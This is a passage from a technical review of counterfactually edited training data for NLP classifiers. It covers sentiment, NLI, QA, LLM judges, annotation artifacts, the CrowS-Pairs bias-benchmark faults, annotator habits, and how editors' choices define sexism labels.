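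Trained on both original and edited reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 81.5% on originals (81.7% in the paper's introduction) and 92.0% on edited reviews. The combined set is twice as large as either set alone, but size explains little of the gain, because training on 3,400 unedited reviews gave only 80.4% on originals and 59.6% on edited reviews. BERT trained on the combined set scored 88.5% on originals, slightly below the 90.2% it reached with the same number of unedited reviews, but its score on edited reviews was higher, at 95.1% compared with 86.1%.

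The edits also helped when ordinary data were plentiful. Adding the 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 originals made the training set only 9% larger, but it raised accuracy on edited reviews from 68.0% to 79.5% for the Bi-LSTM and from 88.3% to 93.9% for BERT, with no loss of accuracy on the originals.

Tests on edited reviews favour a classifier trained on edited reviews, since the same workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Out-of-domain tests are therefore more convincing. Kaushik's group tested classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, and compared training on the combined set of original and edited film reviews with training on 3,400 unedited ones. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy (%) with unedited data first, then with edits.

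| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The gains were largest for two classifiers without pretraining. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, gained 9 to 16 points, and the Bi-LSTM gained 8 to 17. BERT, which is pretrained, gained only 4 or 5.

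Even the gains reported for BERT may be overestimates. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained BERT on the same edited reviews, again with a size-matched control, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Test | Kaushik: unedited | Kaushik: with edits | Qiu: unedited | Qiu: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb originals | 90.2 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
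| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

The two groups report similar scores for BERT trained with edits, and for BERT trained without them and tested on IMDb. But in Qiu's runs, the control trained on unedited reviews scored about 6 points higher on Amazon and Yelp than in the original runs, so editing gave no advantage on Amazon and lowered the score on Yelp. An unusually weak control in the original runs is a likelier explanation than different samples of test reviews, which should have changed the scores with edits as well. Over four out-of-domain tests (the three above and a set of short film-review sentences), edits raised the average score by 0.9 points for BERT and by 0.5 points for RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text.

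### Sentence pairs

The first NLI results were also promising. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 8,300 sentence pairs, made up of roughly 1,670 originals and four revisions of each, and compared it with BERT trained on the same number of unedited SNLI pairs. The model trained on the edited set did better on pairs with rewritten premises (64.6% against 44.6%) and slightly better on pairs with rewritten hypotheses (69.6% against 66.1%), but worse on ordinary SNLI pairs (73.5% against 77.8%). The edits also made the label harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. A network that received only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on the unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the edited set, while always guessing the most common label would give 34.7%.

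BERT trained on all of SNLI's roughly 500,000 pairs scored 74.3% on rewritten hypotheses, higher than when it was trained on the small edited set, but only 54.3% on rewritten premises. A large amount of unedited data can therefore provide some, but not all, of the benefit of the edits.

None of these tests uses sentences from a new source. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested models on MNLI, an NLI dataset whose premises come from ten sources of text instead of photo captions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets: the 8,300 edited and original pairs, a sample of 8,300 unedited pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the unedited sample five times so that the result would not depend on one lucky draw, and ran each round of training 20 times with different settings.

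The edited set was better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the control set of the same size. An earlier study of BoolQ by Daniel Khashabi and two co-authors found much the same, except when an edit was much cheaper than a new question.

Huang's group then counted the distinct word sequences in each training set, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original.

| Distinct sequences | 8,300 unedited pairs | 8,300 with edits | 1,700 originals |
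|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edited set is about 70% as varied as the control. The edits also roughly double the number of four-word sequences in the originals, so they may have helped simply by adding new text.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone, although the edited set contains those originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Huang and his co-authors suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in a size-matched comparison, where edits lowered accuracy on this test from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT and from 52.5% to 45.8% for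 RoBERTa. Their RoBERTa scored 70.4% on one half of MNLI both with and without edits, and on the other half it scored 71.3% without edits and 70.8% with them.

### Training on one type of edit

Joshi and He tested whether a classifier learns only the features that editors change. They used linguistic rules to sort edits of SNLI pairs into six types. Lexical edits replace a few words without changing their parts of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". Insertions and deletions only add or remove words. Quantifier edits change a number word, and negation edits change a "not". "Resemantic" edits replace a short phrase, such as "saw" with "had just met", without changing the rest of the sentence's structure.

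They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of them, all of a single type. The control was a sample of 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table's columns give accuracy (%) on each type of edit.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
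| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or on insertions raised accuracy by over 4 points on the same edit type but lowered it on most others. The worst result came from training on insertions and testing on negation, where accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on unedited data. Training on lexical edits lowered accuracy on all five other types, as the theory of incomplete edits predicts. Resemantic edits carried over better to other types, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with them.

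The method worked better on BoolQ than on SNLI. RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on edited questions alone, so Joshi and He instead replaced 683 of the 9,427 ordinary training questions with edits of one type. Lexical edits raised accuracy on lexically edited questions from 65.8% to 77.4% and also improved it on every other type tested. Negation edits raised accuracy on their own type from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by about 2 points on lexical and resemantic edits. The edits made up only 7% of the training set, and RoBERTa could still use the remaining questions to learn features that the editors had not changed, which may be why the side effects were smaller than on SNLI.

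### Size, diversity and pretraining

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Classifiers trained on edits do better on edited test examples, at least when the training edits are as varied as the test edits. Whether they also do better on text from a new source depends on how many examples there are, how much the edits vary and how well the model was pretrained.

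Joshi and He compared edited and unedited training sets of the same size, at different sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 SNLI examples, edited data gave better accuracy on MNLI. Above that, the advantage shrank and unedited data eventually did better. For BoolQ, they tested on a second reading-comprehension dataset, where edited and unedited data did about equally well at 1,000 examples. Adding more edited data then lowered the score.

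The linear models assume unlimited data, so they can't explain an effect of dataset size. The effect probably comes from how many relevant features the data covers. In a few hundred unedited pairs, many relevant features occur too rarely to learn, and an edit makes one of them obvious. Each further unedited pair describes a new scene and may contain a feature that the earlier ones lacked, while another edit often repeats a change that editors have already made many times. In the full edited SNLI set, 8,300 pairs describe only about 1,700 scenes, with small changes. The film-review set was smaller, and half of its texts were original reviews, which may be one reason edits did better there.

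Using more types of edit helps, even without more data. Joshi and He started with a training set that contained only insertions and added one type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and training on all of them gave higher accuracy than training on unedited data.

Pretraining leaves less for a model to learn from edits. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. A better pretrained model needs fewer examples to learn that a feature matters, so it can benefit from features that occur only occasionally in a varied sample, and edited data have fewer of these features. The size of RoBERTa's drop is uncertain, since Qiu's group found roughly a tie between edited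 and unedited data for the same model and test.

### Using the pairs themselves

All of these classifiers were trained on originals and edits in shuffled order, with no record of which edit came from which original. Training therefore could not use the fact that a particular change had flipped the label. Several methods add this pairing information.

Gradient supervision, from Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, uses the direction of the edit. Suppose $x_i$ is the vector that represents a negative review and $x_j$ is the vector for its positive edit. The difference $\hat{g}_i = x_j - x_i$ is the direction in which the classifier's output should change. The direction in which the output actually rises fastest is the gradient $g_i = \nabla_x f(x_i)$. An extra penalty measures the angle between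 the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot \hat{g}_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert}$$

The penalty is 0 if the directions agree and 2 if they are opposite. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

When a simple network was trained on the edited film reviews, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp, with no change in the training data. For NLI, adding edits without the penalty lowered accuracy on MNLI from 46.0% to 42.4%, even though it made the training set several times as large. The penalty brought accuracy back up to 46.8%. But most of that recovery may have little to do with the edits, because accuracy was still 45.7% when Teney and colleagues computed the penalty from random pairs of texts instead of pairs linked by an edit. On the film reviews,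 in contrast, random pairs reduced accuracy to about chance.

Gradient supervision could also make incomplete edits more harmful. Wherever the original and the edit have the same values, $\hat{g}_i$ is zero, so the penalty discourages the classifier from responding to anything the editor left alone. Qiu and colleagues designed their method to do the opposite. It adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels:

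$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ip}$ is the similarity between text $i$ and a text $p$ with the same label, and $n$ runs over the texts in the same batch with a different label. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar texts count. Text $i$'s own edit is always among the texts $n$, and the model must use the edited words to separate the two. The other texts $n$ differ from text $i$ in many ways, so training also encourages the model to keep using the unedited words.

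Qiu's group tested this on four pretrained models and both tasks. In all eight model-task combinations, their method averaged 0.8 to 3.0 points higher on out-of-domain tests than ordinary training on the same edits. Gradient supervision beat ordinary training in five of the eight.

Some of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss and would occur without edits. On sentiment, RoBERTa averaged 87.1% with ordinary training on unedited reviews, 89.5% with a contrastive method on the same number of unedited reviews, and 89.9% with Qiu's method and human edits. The edits helped more on NLI with BERT, where the best contrastive method without edits averaged 52.4% and Qiu's method averaged 55.6%.

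Putting each original in the same batch as its edits is easy, but it doesn't reliably help on its own. With the ordinary loss, it raised RoBERTa's average on NLI from 63.8% to 66.0% but lowered the average of T5, another pretrained model, from 63.9% to 62.8%. The choice of edits also mattered. BERT's average rose from 53.9% to 55.6% when the contrastive loss ignored neutral pairs, perhaps because sentences can be unrelated in so many ways that neutral pairs have little in common. *SALAD* (2025), a later contrastive method in which a language model writes the edits, likewise uses only changes between entailment and contradiction.

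Qiu and colleagues also compared T5 trained on 8,300 edited and original pairs with T5 trained on 20,000 unedited ones. The model trained on the smaller set averaged 64.5% across five tests, compared with 61.2% for the other. About 86% of that advantage came from one test, which checks whether a model is misled by how many words two sentences share. On the two halves of MNLI, the model trained on the smaller set led by only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

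### Larger language models

Experiments from 2026 use larger models, but another language model usually writes the edits. None of the following experiments compares training a large model on human edits with training it on an equal number of new unedited examples, so they don't settle whether human edits still help.

Edits often add little to ordinary fine-tuning. *Macro* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-12B on two multilingual classification tasks. Fine-tuning on the original data produced most of the improvement over the untuned model. Adding edits from the paper's own generator raised accuracy a little on both tasks, while adding edits from another generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The training sets with edits were larger, so the drop can't be due to a lack of data.

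Gains are larger when the test contains edits, as they were in 2019. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Adding edits to the training data raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, and accuracy on pairs of originals and edits from 62.8% to 74.6%. The control used only the original data, so its training set was smaller. But edits don't always help on such tests. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used training edits written by language models and test edits written by people. On NLI, training on edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, but edits lowered accuracy in English. The researchers tuned the number of training examples along with other settings, so the experiment was not designed to keep training sets the same size.

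The application closest to alignment is a "judge", a model that checks whether another model's answer meets a criterion. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained judges from Qwen3-8B on six criteria. For each labelled answer, a language model wrote a near-copy that should get the opposite verdict. A second model compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if the second model chose the intended answer both times. They then trained the judge both to give a verdict on a single answer and to choose which of two answers meets the criterion.

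In use, the judge receives one answer at a time. Its average macro-F1 on that task, a score that gives both verdicts equal weight however common they are, was 90.4, compared with 87.9 for a judge trained without the pairs. The judge trained without the pairs had fewer training examples, so some of the 2.5-point gain may come from the extra data. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untuned model's 74.5. The gains varied by criterion. The score for detecting made-up facts rose from 94.9 to 99.6, and the score for criminal content rose from 89.4 to 91.3. The score for unsafe content that slips through rose by about one point, no more than the variation between runs.

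Zangooei and colleagues suggest concentrating edits on answers that are hard for the judge to classify. Active learning is based on the same idea, using a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) apply a version of it to distillation, the training of a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They select questions for which the teacher only narrowly prefers one answer. A language model then edits the accompanying passage so that the same question has a different answer, for example by changing a date or a name throughout.

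Their analysis also connects the size of edits to their diversity. Suppose the student and the teacher give the same answers on every original and every edit. Both must then switch answers somewhere between an original and its edit, so both decision boundaries pass through that gap. If no edit is larger than $\alpha$, and every point on either boundary is within $\epsilon$ of such a crossing, the boundaries are at most $\alpha + \epsilon$ apart. Making edits smaller reduces $\alpha$, but reducing $\epsilon$ requires edits spread over many kinds of case.

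Without edits, students learned less from questions on which the teacher was uncertain than from questions on which it was confident. T5 students trained on 32 pairs of original and edited questions gave exactly the right answer on TriviaQA 8.8 percentage points more often than students trained on unedited questions. Kehelella and Dutta describe the two training budgets as equal.

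## Patterns that editors leave in the data

Some of the disappointing training results come from the edits themselves. Editors reuse the kinds of edits that have worked before and imitate the examples in their instructions, so their texts also contain annotation artifacts. Researchers have found these artifacts by counting words in the edited texts and by rereading the texts alongside the originals.

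### Recognising edited text

Kaushik and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on originals and edits might learn to tell them apart and then apply different rules to each, so they tested how well three classifiers could separate the two. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, an SVM reached 67.4% accuracy, Naive Bayes 69.2% and BERT 77.3%. The NLI data contain two edits for every original, so always answering "edited" is right 66.7% of the time. BERT scored 64.8% on pairs with rewritten premises and 69.7% on pairs with rewritten hypotheses, and the two simpler classifiers did no better than 66.7%.

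Edits to reviews are probably easier to detect because reviews are longer and the workers reused a small set of words. When they made a negative review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". The NLI result is less reassuring than it looks, because if two thirds of the texts are edits, a classifier can detect faint signs of editing and still score highest by answering "edited" every time.

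In the film-review data, recognising an edit doesn't reveal the label, because the workers edited equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A dataset of harmful posts might lack that balance. If a team collects 1,000 harmful posts, pays people to rewrite each one to be harmless, and trains a filter on all 2,000 texts, every edited text is harmless and every original is harmful. A classifier that spots edits as well as BERT did would get 77% of the labels right without learning anything about harm. It would do equally well on a test set made the same way, but fail on real posts, which nobody has edited.

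Adding 1,000 unedited harmless posts would weaken this cue but not remove it, because every edited text would still be harmless, while half of the unedited ones would be harmful. Editing in both directions, as Kaushik's group did, fixes this. The same applies to lie detection if every honest text in the data is an edited lie.

Even when editing is balanced, a network could learn to treat originals and edited copies differently. Kaushik's group took the original training reviews, deleted every word that workers had changed, and trained classifiers on the rest. The remaining words fit either opinion, yet the SVM, Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still labelled 58% to 60% of the test reviews correctly, while BERT was at chance. So the unedited words contain a faint clue to the original opinion, and in the edited copy the same clue points to the wrong label. A network that recognises edits could follow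 the clue in originals and reverse it in copies, so the copies would no longer cancel it. A classifier that gives each word a fixed weight can't do this, because it can't make the meaning of one cue depend on another. Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether their networks did this, but the Bi-LSTM's large gains on reviews from other websites suggest that it did not rely on it heavily.

### How a favourite edit becomes a shortcut

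Negating a sentence is often the easiest way to contradict it. When Kaushik's workers turned entailed hypotheses into contradictions, "no" was among the ten words they added most often. In the reverse direction, one worker given a premise about an older man with glasses changed "The man has no glasses" (contradiction) to "The man wears glasses" (entailment). Both kinds of edit leave the negation in the contradictory hypothesis.

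Suppose a dataset has 100 entailed hypotheses and 100 contradictions, and "not" occurs in 2 of the entailed hypotheses and 8 of the contradictions. Editors rewrite every hypothesis to flip its label, and the dataset keeps both versions. If the editors leave each "not" in place and change other words, "not" occurs in 10 hypotheses with each label. If they instead insert "not" into 30 entailed hypotheses to make them false and delete it from the 8 contradictions to make them true, it occurs in at least 38 contradictions but only 2 entailed hypotheses.

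| Training data | Contradictions with "not" | Entailed hypotheses with "not" | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Originals plus edits that leave "not" in place | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Originals plus edits that add or delete "not" | 40 | 2 | 95% |

Each edit in the last row may be correct and minimal. The shortcut exists only in the dataset as a whole, so a reviewer who checks edits one at a time will not see it.

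Joshi and He found this pattern in the real NLI edits. Contradiction was already the most common label among original hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", and adding the edits raised its share. Changes to a negation made up only about 3% of the edits they sorted by type. A small number of similar edits can evidently have this effect, presumably because people seldom use negation when they describe a photo.

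They then trained some models on edited data and others on the same number of unedited SNLI pairs. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without. Their second test is more convincing because it replaces this artificial phrase with ordinary MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy there was 55.7% with edits and 63.3% without, a gap nearly twice as large as the typical variation between runs.

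Edits strengthened a second link, between word overlap and entailment. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and this was true even more often in the edited data. This is probably because cutting an unsupported detail is an easy way to make a hypothesis follow from the premise. One worker turned "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" from neutral to entailed by deleting the last two words. Whether this artifact harms models is less clear. On a test where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow, models scored below 10% with or without edits, so the test could hardly show any harm from them. In experiments by Qiu's group, edits improved T5's score on a word-overlap test, which suggests they may help instead.

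Rewriting the premise can counteract the negation shortcut. If a worker removes the glasses from the premise and leaves the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" unchanged, "no" occurs in an entailed hypothesis. "Sleeping", another old sign of contradiction, was among the words workers most often added to premises to turn a contradiction into an entailment, apparently to make a hypothesis about people sleeping true. Kaushik's data contain as many rewritten premises as rewritten hypotheses, but this was not enough to offset the negations.

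Joshi and He again mainly recommend more varied edits. Variety raised accuracy on MNLI, but they did not check whether it also weakened the link between negation and contradiction. They also suggest two other remedies, neither of which they tested. A language model could propose edits to many parts of a sentence while people supply only the labels, or the training method could limit how much a classifier relies on the words that editors changed.

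### Counting every word

Gardner and colleagues looked for words biased toward one label in two sets of expert edits, the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets. They also measured each word's edit sensitivity, which is how often the label changed in edited texts containing that word. In BoolQ the median sensitivity was 0.43, close to the 0.5 they recommend based on their mathematical model. Many words in the original questions occurred too often with the answer "yes", but almost no word in the edited questions showed a detectable bias. In IMDb every edit flipped the label, so the sensitivity was 1.0 for every word, and the word statistics looked much the same before and after editing.

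Gardner's group attribute the difference to edit sensitivity, but much of the improvement in BoolQ may have a simpler cause. About 62% of all BoolQ answers are "yes", so a harmless word such as "the" should occur with "yes" about 62% of the time and fail a test that expects 50%. If editors flip 43% of the labels whatever the words are, the share of "yes" becomes

$$0.62 \times 0.57 + 0.38 \times 0.43 \approx 0.52$$

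and most words pass. A researcher could get a similar result without any edits by dropping some of the "yes" questions. The edited set is also small, at 339 questions. A word that occurs 30 times in it must reach a share of 65% to fail even a lenient test at the 5% level, so moderate biases would go unnoticed.

The IMDb result also looks worse than it is. Editors delete "bad" and add "great", so these words still predict the label after editing, and a practical classifier should use them. When editors leave a word such as "horror" in place, the label of the review around it flips. The word is therefore as biased in the edited reviews as in the originals, but in the opposite direction, and the two biases cancel when a classifier trains on both. Gardner and colleagues examined the edited reviews by themselves, so their result doesn't show this cancellation.

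The advice to flip about half of the labels therefore has little direct support from experiments. BoolQ and IMDb differ in task, text length and label balance as well as in edit sensitivity, and nobody on the project varied the share of flips while keeping the rest fixed. Gardner's group found better evidence for filtering the data. They used an existing method that selects "ambiguous" training examples by following a model's predictions during training. After balancing the labels, they found far fewer biased words in the ambiguous part of SNLI than in a random sample of the same size. However, filtering can remove nearly every example that contains a heavily biased word such as "nobody". With matched pairs, a filter would also have to keep or drop both texts together, because an edit can't cancel bias without its original.

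### Pairs that change more than one thing

An edit can also change something other than the property it is meant to isolate. The best-documented cases come from *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of 1,508 sentence pairs for measuring stereotypes in masked language models, which predict missing words. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence with a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then rewrote it to be about an advantaged group. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) gives the example of "Women don't know how to drive", which becomes "Men don't know how to drive".

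These edits have no correct label to flip, so researchers add up the probabilities a model assigns to the words the two sentences share and record which sentence has the higher total. A model without bias should favour the stereotype in 50% of the pairs. The comparison makes sense only if the group is all that changes, because otherwise a model may favour one sentence for containing a more common verb. A similar benchmark, StereoSet, uses sentences that differ in a single word.

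Other annotators checked the pairs, and the final set kept only those on which they agreed, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). Many faults remained. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited both benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and questioned whether the pairs validly measure stereotyping. Névéol, Dupont and colleagues found some of the same problems when they translated the sentences for *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), and they counted three kinds of faulty pair.

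| Fault | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The wording changes elsewhere, but the meaning stays the same | 22 | "pretending like women are" becomes "acting like men are" |
| A second change alters the meaning | 64 | Women "always get into situations", but men "don't always" |
| The two sentences are about different kinds of group | 64 | Bob is turned down for being "poor" in one and "white" in the other |

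Together these faults affect at most 150 pairs, or 10% of the benchmark. Névéol's group rewrote the faulty pairs in both English and French, and tested models on the repaired set. They also left out sentences that were too American to translate and added 210 pairs based on stereotypes from French volunteers. BERT favoured the stereotype in 60.5% of the original pairs and 61.3% of the new set, while RoBERTa favoured it in 65.4% and 65.1%. *BLOOM* (2022), which presents a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, used the repaired pairs and notes that the repairs did not significantly change earlier results.

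This doesn't show that the faults were harmless. If a model favours the stereotype in 60% of the faulty pairs and the repair lowers this to 50%, the overall score across the 1,508 pairs falls by only one point. But someone who looks at a single faulty pair, or at a small category such as disability, could still draw the wrong conclusion.

Rewriting the pairs also can't settle whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. Névéol's group asked 52 volunteers to assign translated sentences to a type of bias, such as gender or religion, and collected 2,599 judgments. The volunteers chose the original category alone in only half of these, and in 18% they said the sentence showed no bias of any type. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41. Some of the disagreement came from the move to another country. But one disputed sentence says that Marie was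 scared of a spider and shrieked, which fits a stereotype about women and could just as well be a plain description of Marie.

Researchers kept using both benchmarks after the audit. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* still counts the minimal-pair design as a major strength of *CrowS-Pairs* because it allows fine-grained measurement. But *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleans both datasets before comparing them. It also notes that many pairs labelled as stereotypes and many labelled as anti-stereotypes express the same idea with the two sentences in reverse order, so the data cover fewer ideas than the labels suggest. *CrowS-Pairs* itself warns that a low score does not guarantee that a model is free of stereotypes.

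### Who writes, and what they read first

Some patterns are specific to individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote questions or hypotheses from scratch: OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI (the NLI dataset with varied sources). They trained BERT on each dataset twice, the second time with a code that identified the writer of each example.

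| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

The code identifying the writer helped BERT in all three cases, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. A writer's identity gives no information about science or logic, so BERT must have used it to exploit personal habits. BERT can often recognise a writer from the text alone, without the code. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In MNLI, however, the scores for the five most productive writers were below 0.5.

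Geva's group then tested BERT on writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of five groups of writers was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the data. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. To check whether some writers simply produced harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the difficulty had come mostly from the model's unfamiliarity with the writer's habits. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the dataset is large and depends less on its most productive writers.

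Their remedy is to use different people for the training and test sets. This stops the editors' habits from inflating the test score, and the lower scores on OpenBookQA show how large that inflation can be. The habits still remain in the training data. Kaushik and colleagues divided the reviews into training and test sets after the editing was done, so the same person's edits could be in both. Personal habits may matter less in their data, because 518 people wrote about 11,500 edits, an average of 22 each. The IMDb contrast sets come from only three experts, who could easily have shared a style, but those edits were used just for testing.

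Using separate groups of writers doesn't remove habits that come from the instructions, because every group reads the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, with the examples that workers wrote. The most common word pattern in each set of instructions occurred, on average, in 72.7% of the sample questions and about 60% of the collected data. In the part of one dataset that deals with how long events last, all three sample questions began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions. Workers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In the Quoref dataset, questions of the form "What is the name ..." made up 36% of the samples and nearly 60% of the collected data.

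Parmar's group trained T5 only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller version averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it, and the larger version averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training the smaller version on all the data shrank its gap from 13.7 points to 4.0, so most of the gap came from the lack of questions without the pattern in the training data, rather than from those questions being harder. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, the score on questions without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9.

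To test whether the instructions cause the pattern, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions to read. With samples, 68% of the questions about durations used "how long", compared with 38% without. For the Quoref task, 32% of the questions asked for a name with samples, compared with 8% without. The experiment is very small, and graduate students are not crowdworkers, but the effect is large in both tasks.

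Instructions for minimal edits carry a similar risk. If the sample edit inserts "not", many workers will probably insert "not" too, with the results shown in the earlier table. Leaving out the samples would avoid this, but what counts as an unnecessary change is hard to explain without an example. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of earlier examples, and checking the incoming texts for patterns during collection. They did not test either idea. A longer list of samples may not be enough by itself, because the five datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many samples in their instructions.

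## How editors' choices decide what counts as harmful language

A classifier trained on edited posts learns the editors' idea of sexism as part of the label. Word counts can reveal the editors' habits, but not whether their idea of sexism is right.

### Two edits of one review

Two workers' edits of the same film review overlapped by 25.5% on average. This figure can make their agreement seem lower than it was, because it divides the number of positions both workers changed by the number that either changed. If each worker changed ten positions, an overlap of 25.5% means they had about four in common. The longest reviews had an overlap of 16.2%, which would mean about three in common. Two workers who each picked a tenth of the words at random would overlap by only about 5%.

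The workers agreed somewhat more on which words to replace (19.3%) than on where to insert new ones (14.3%). Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of the revisions, so most of the disagreement probably comes from there being several valid ways to edit a review to fit the same label. Long reviews can be edited in the most ways, because they give more reasons for liking or disliking a film. Some of the disagreement may be error, such as a needless change or an overlooked opinion, but the measure can't distinguish errors from valid alternatives.

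How an editor makes a review positive hardly affects what "positive" means, because readers will agree that both revised reviews are positive. But they may disagree about whether two edits of a sexist post both make it harmless.

### A codebook for sexism

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, tried to settle the definition before anyone edited. They started from scales that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, which ask people whether they agree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." A team member with a background in social psychology sorted the statements from seven scales into four kinds of sexist content:

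- expectations about how women or men should behave;
- stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes;
- endorsements of inequality;
- denial that inequality exists, or rejection of feminism.

The scales measure opinions, so they don't cover insults. The researchers therefore added codes for phrasing, which separate abuse aimed at someone's sex from ordinary rudeness. A post counts as sexist if its content or its phrasing is sexist.

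Mechanical Turk workers had to label four of five test sentences correctly to take part. Five workers then labelled each post, and the majority decided its label. The posts included samples from two sets of tweets that earlier researchers had collected as examples of sexism. Under the codebook, only 278 of 678 tweets in one sample and 183 of 678 in the other counted as sexist. Some of the others were rude but not sexist by that standard, such as one wishing that a woman on television would be hit by a bus.

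The researchers then asked workers to change each sexist post as little as possible so that it was coherent and no longer sexist. They gave two possible edits of "women are usually not as smart as men". "Women are usually as smart as men" withdraws the claim, while "women are usually not as tall as men" keeps the comparison but makes it about height. Someone who thinks sexism means belittling women would accept both edits, but someone who objects to all generalisations about women would reject the second, and could point out that the codebook lists comparisons between the sexes as a kind of sexist content.

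Other workers found 2.3% of the edits still sexist, and the researchers discarded these. Agreement about content was 0.62 for the original posts and 0.86 for the edits, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

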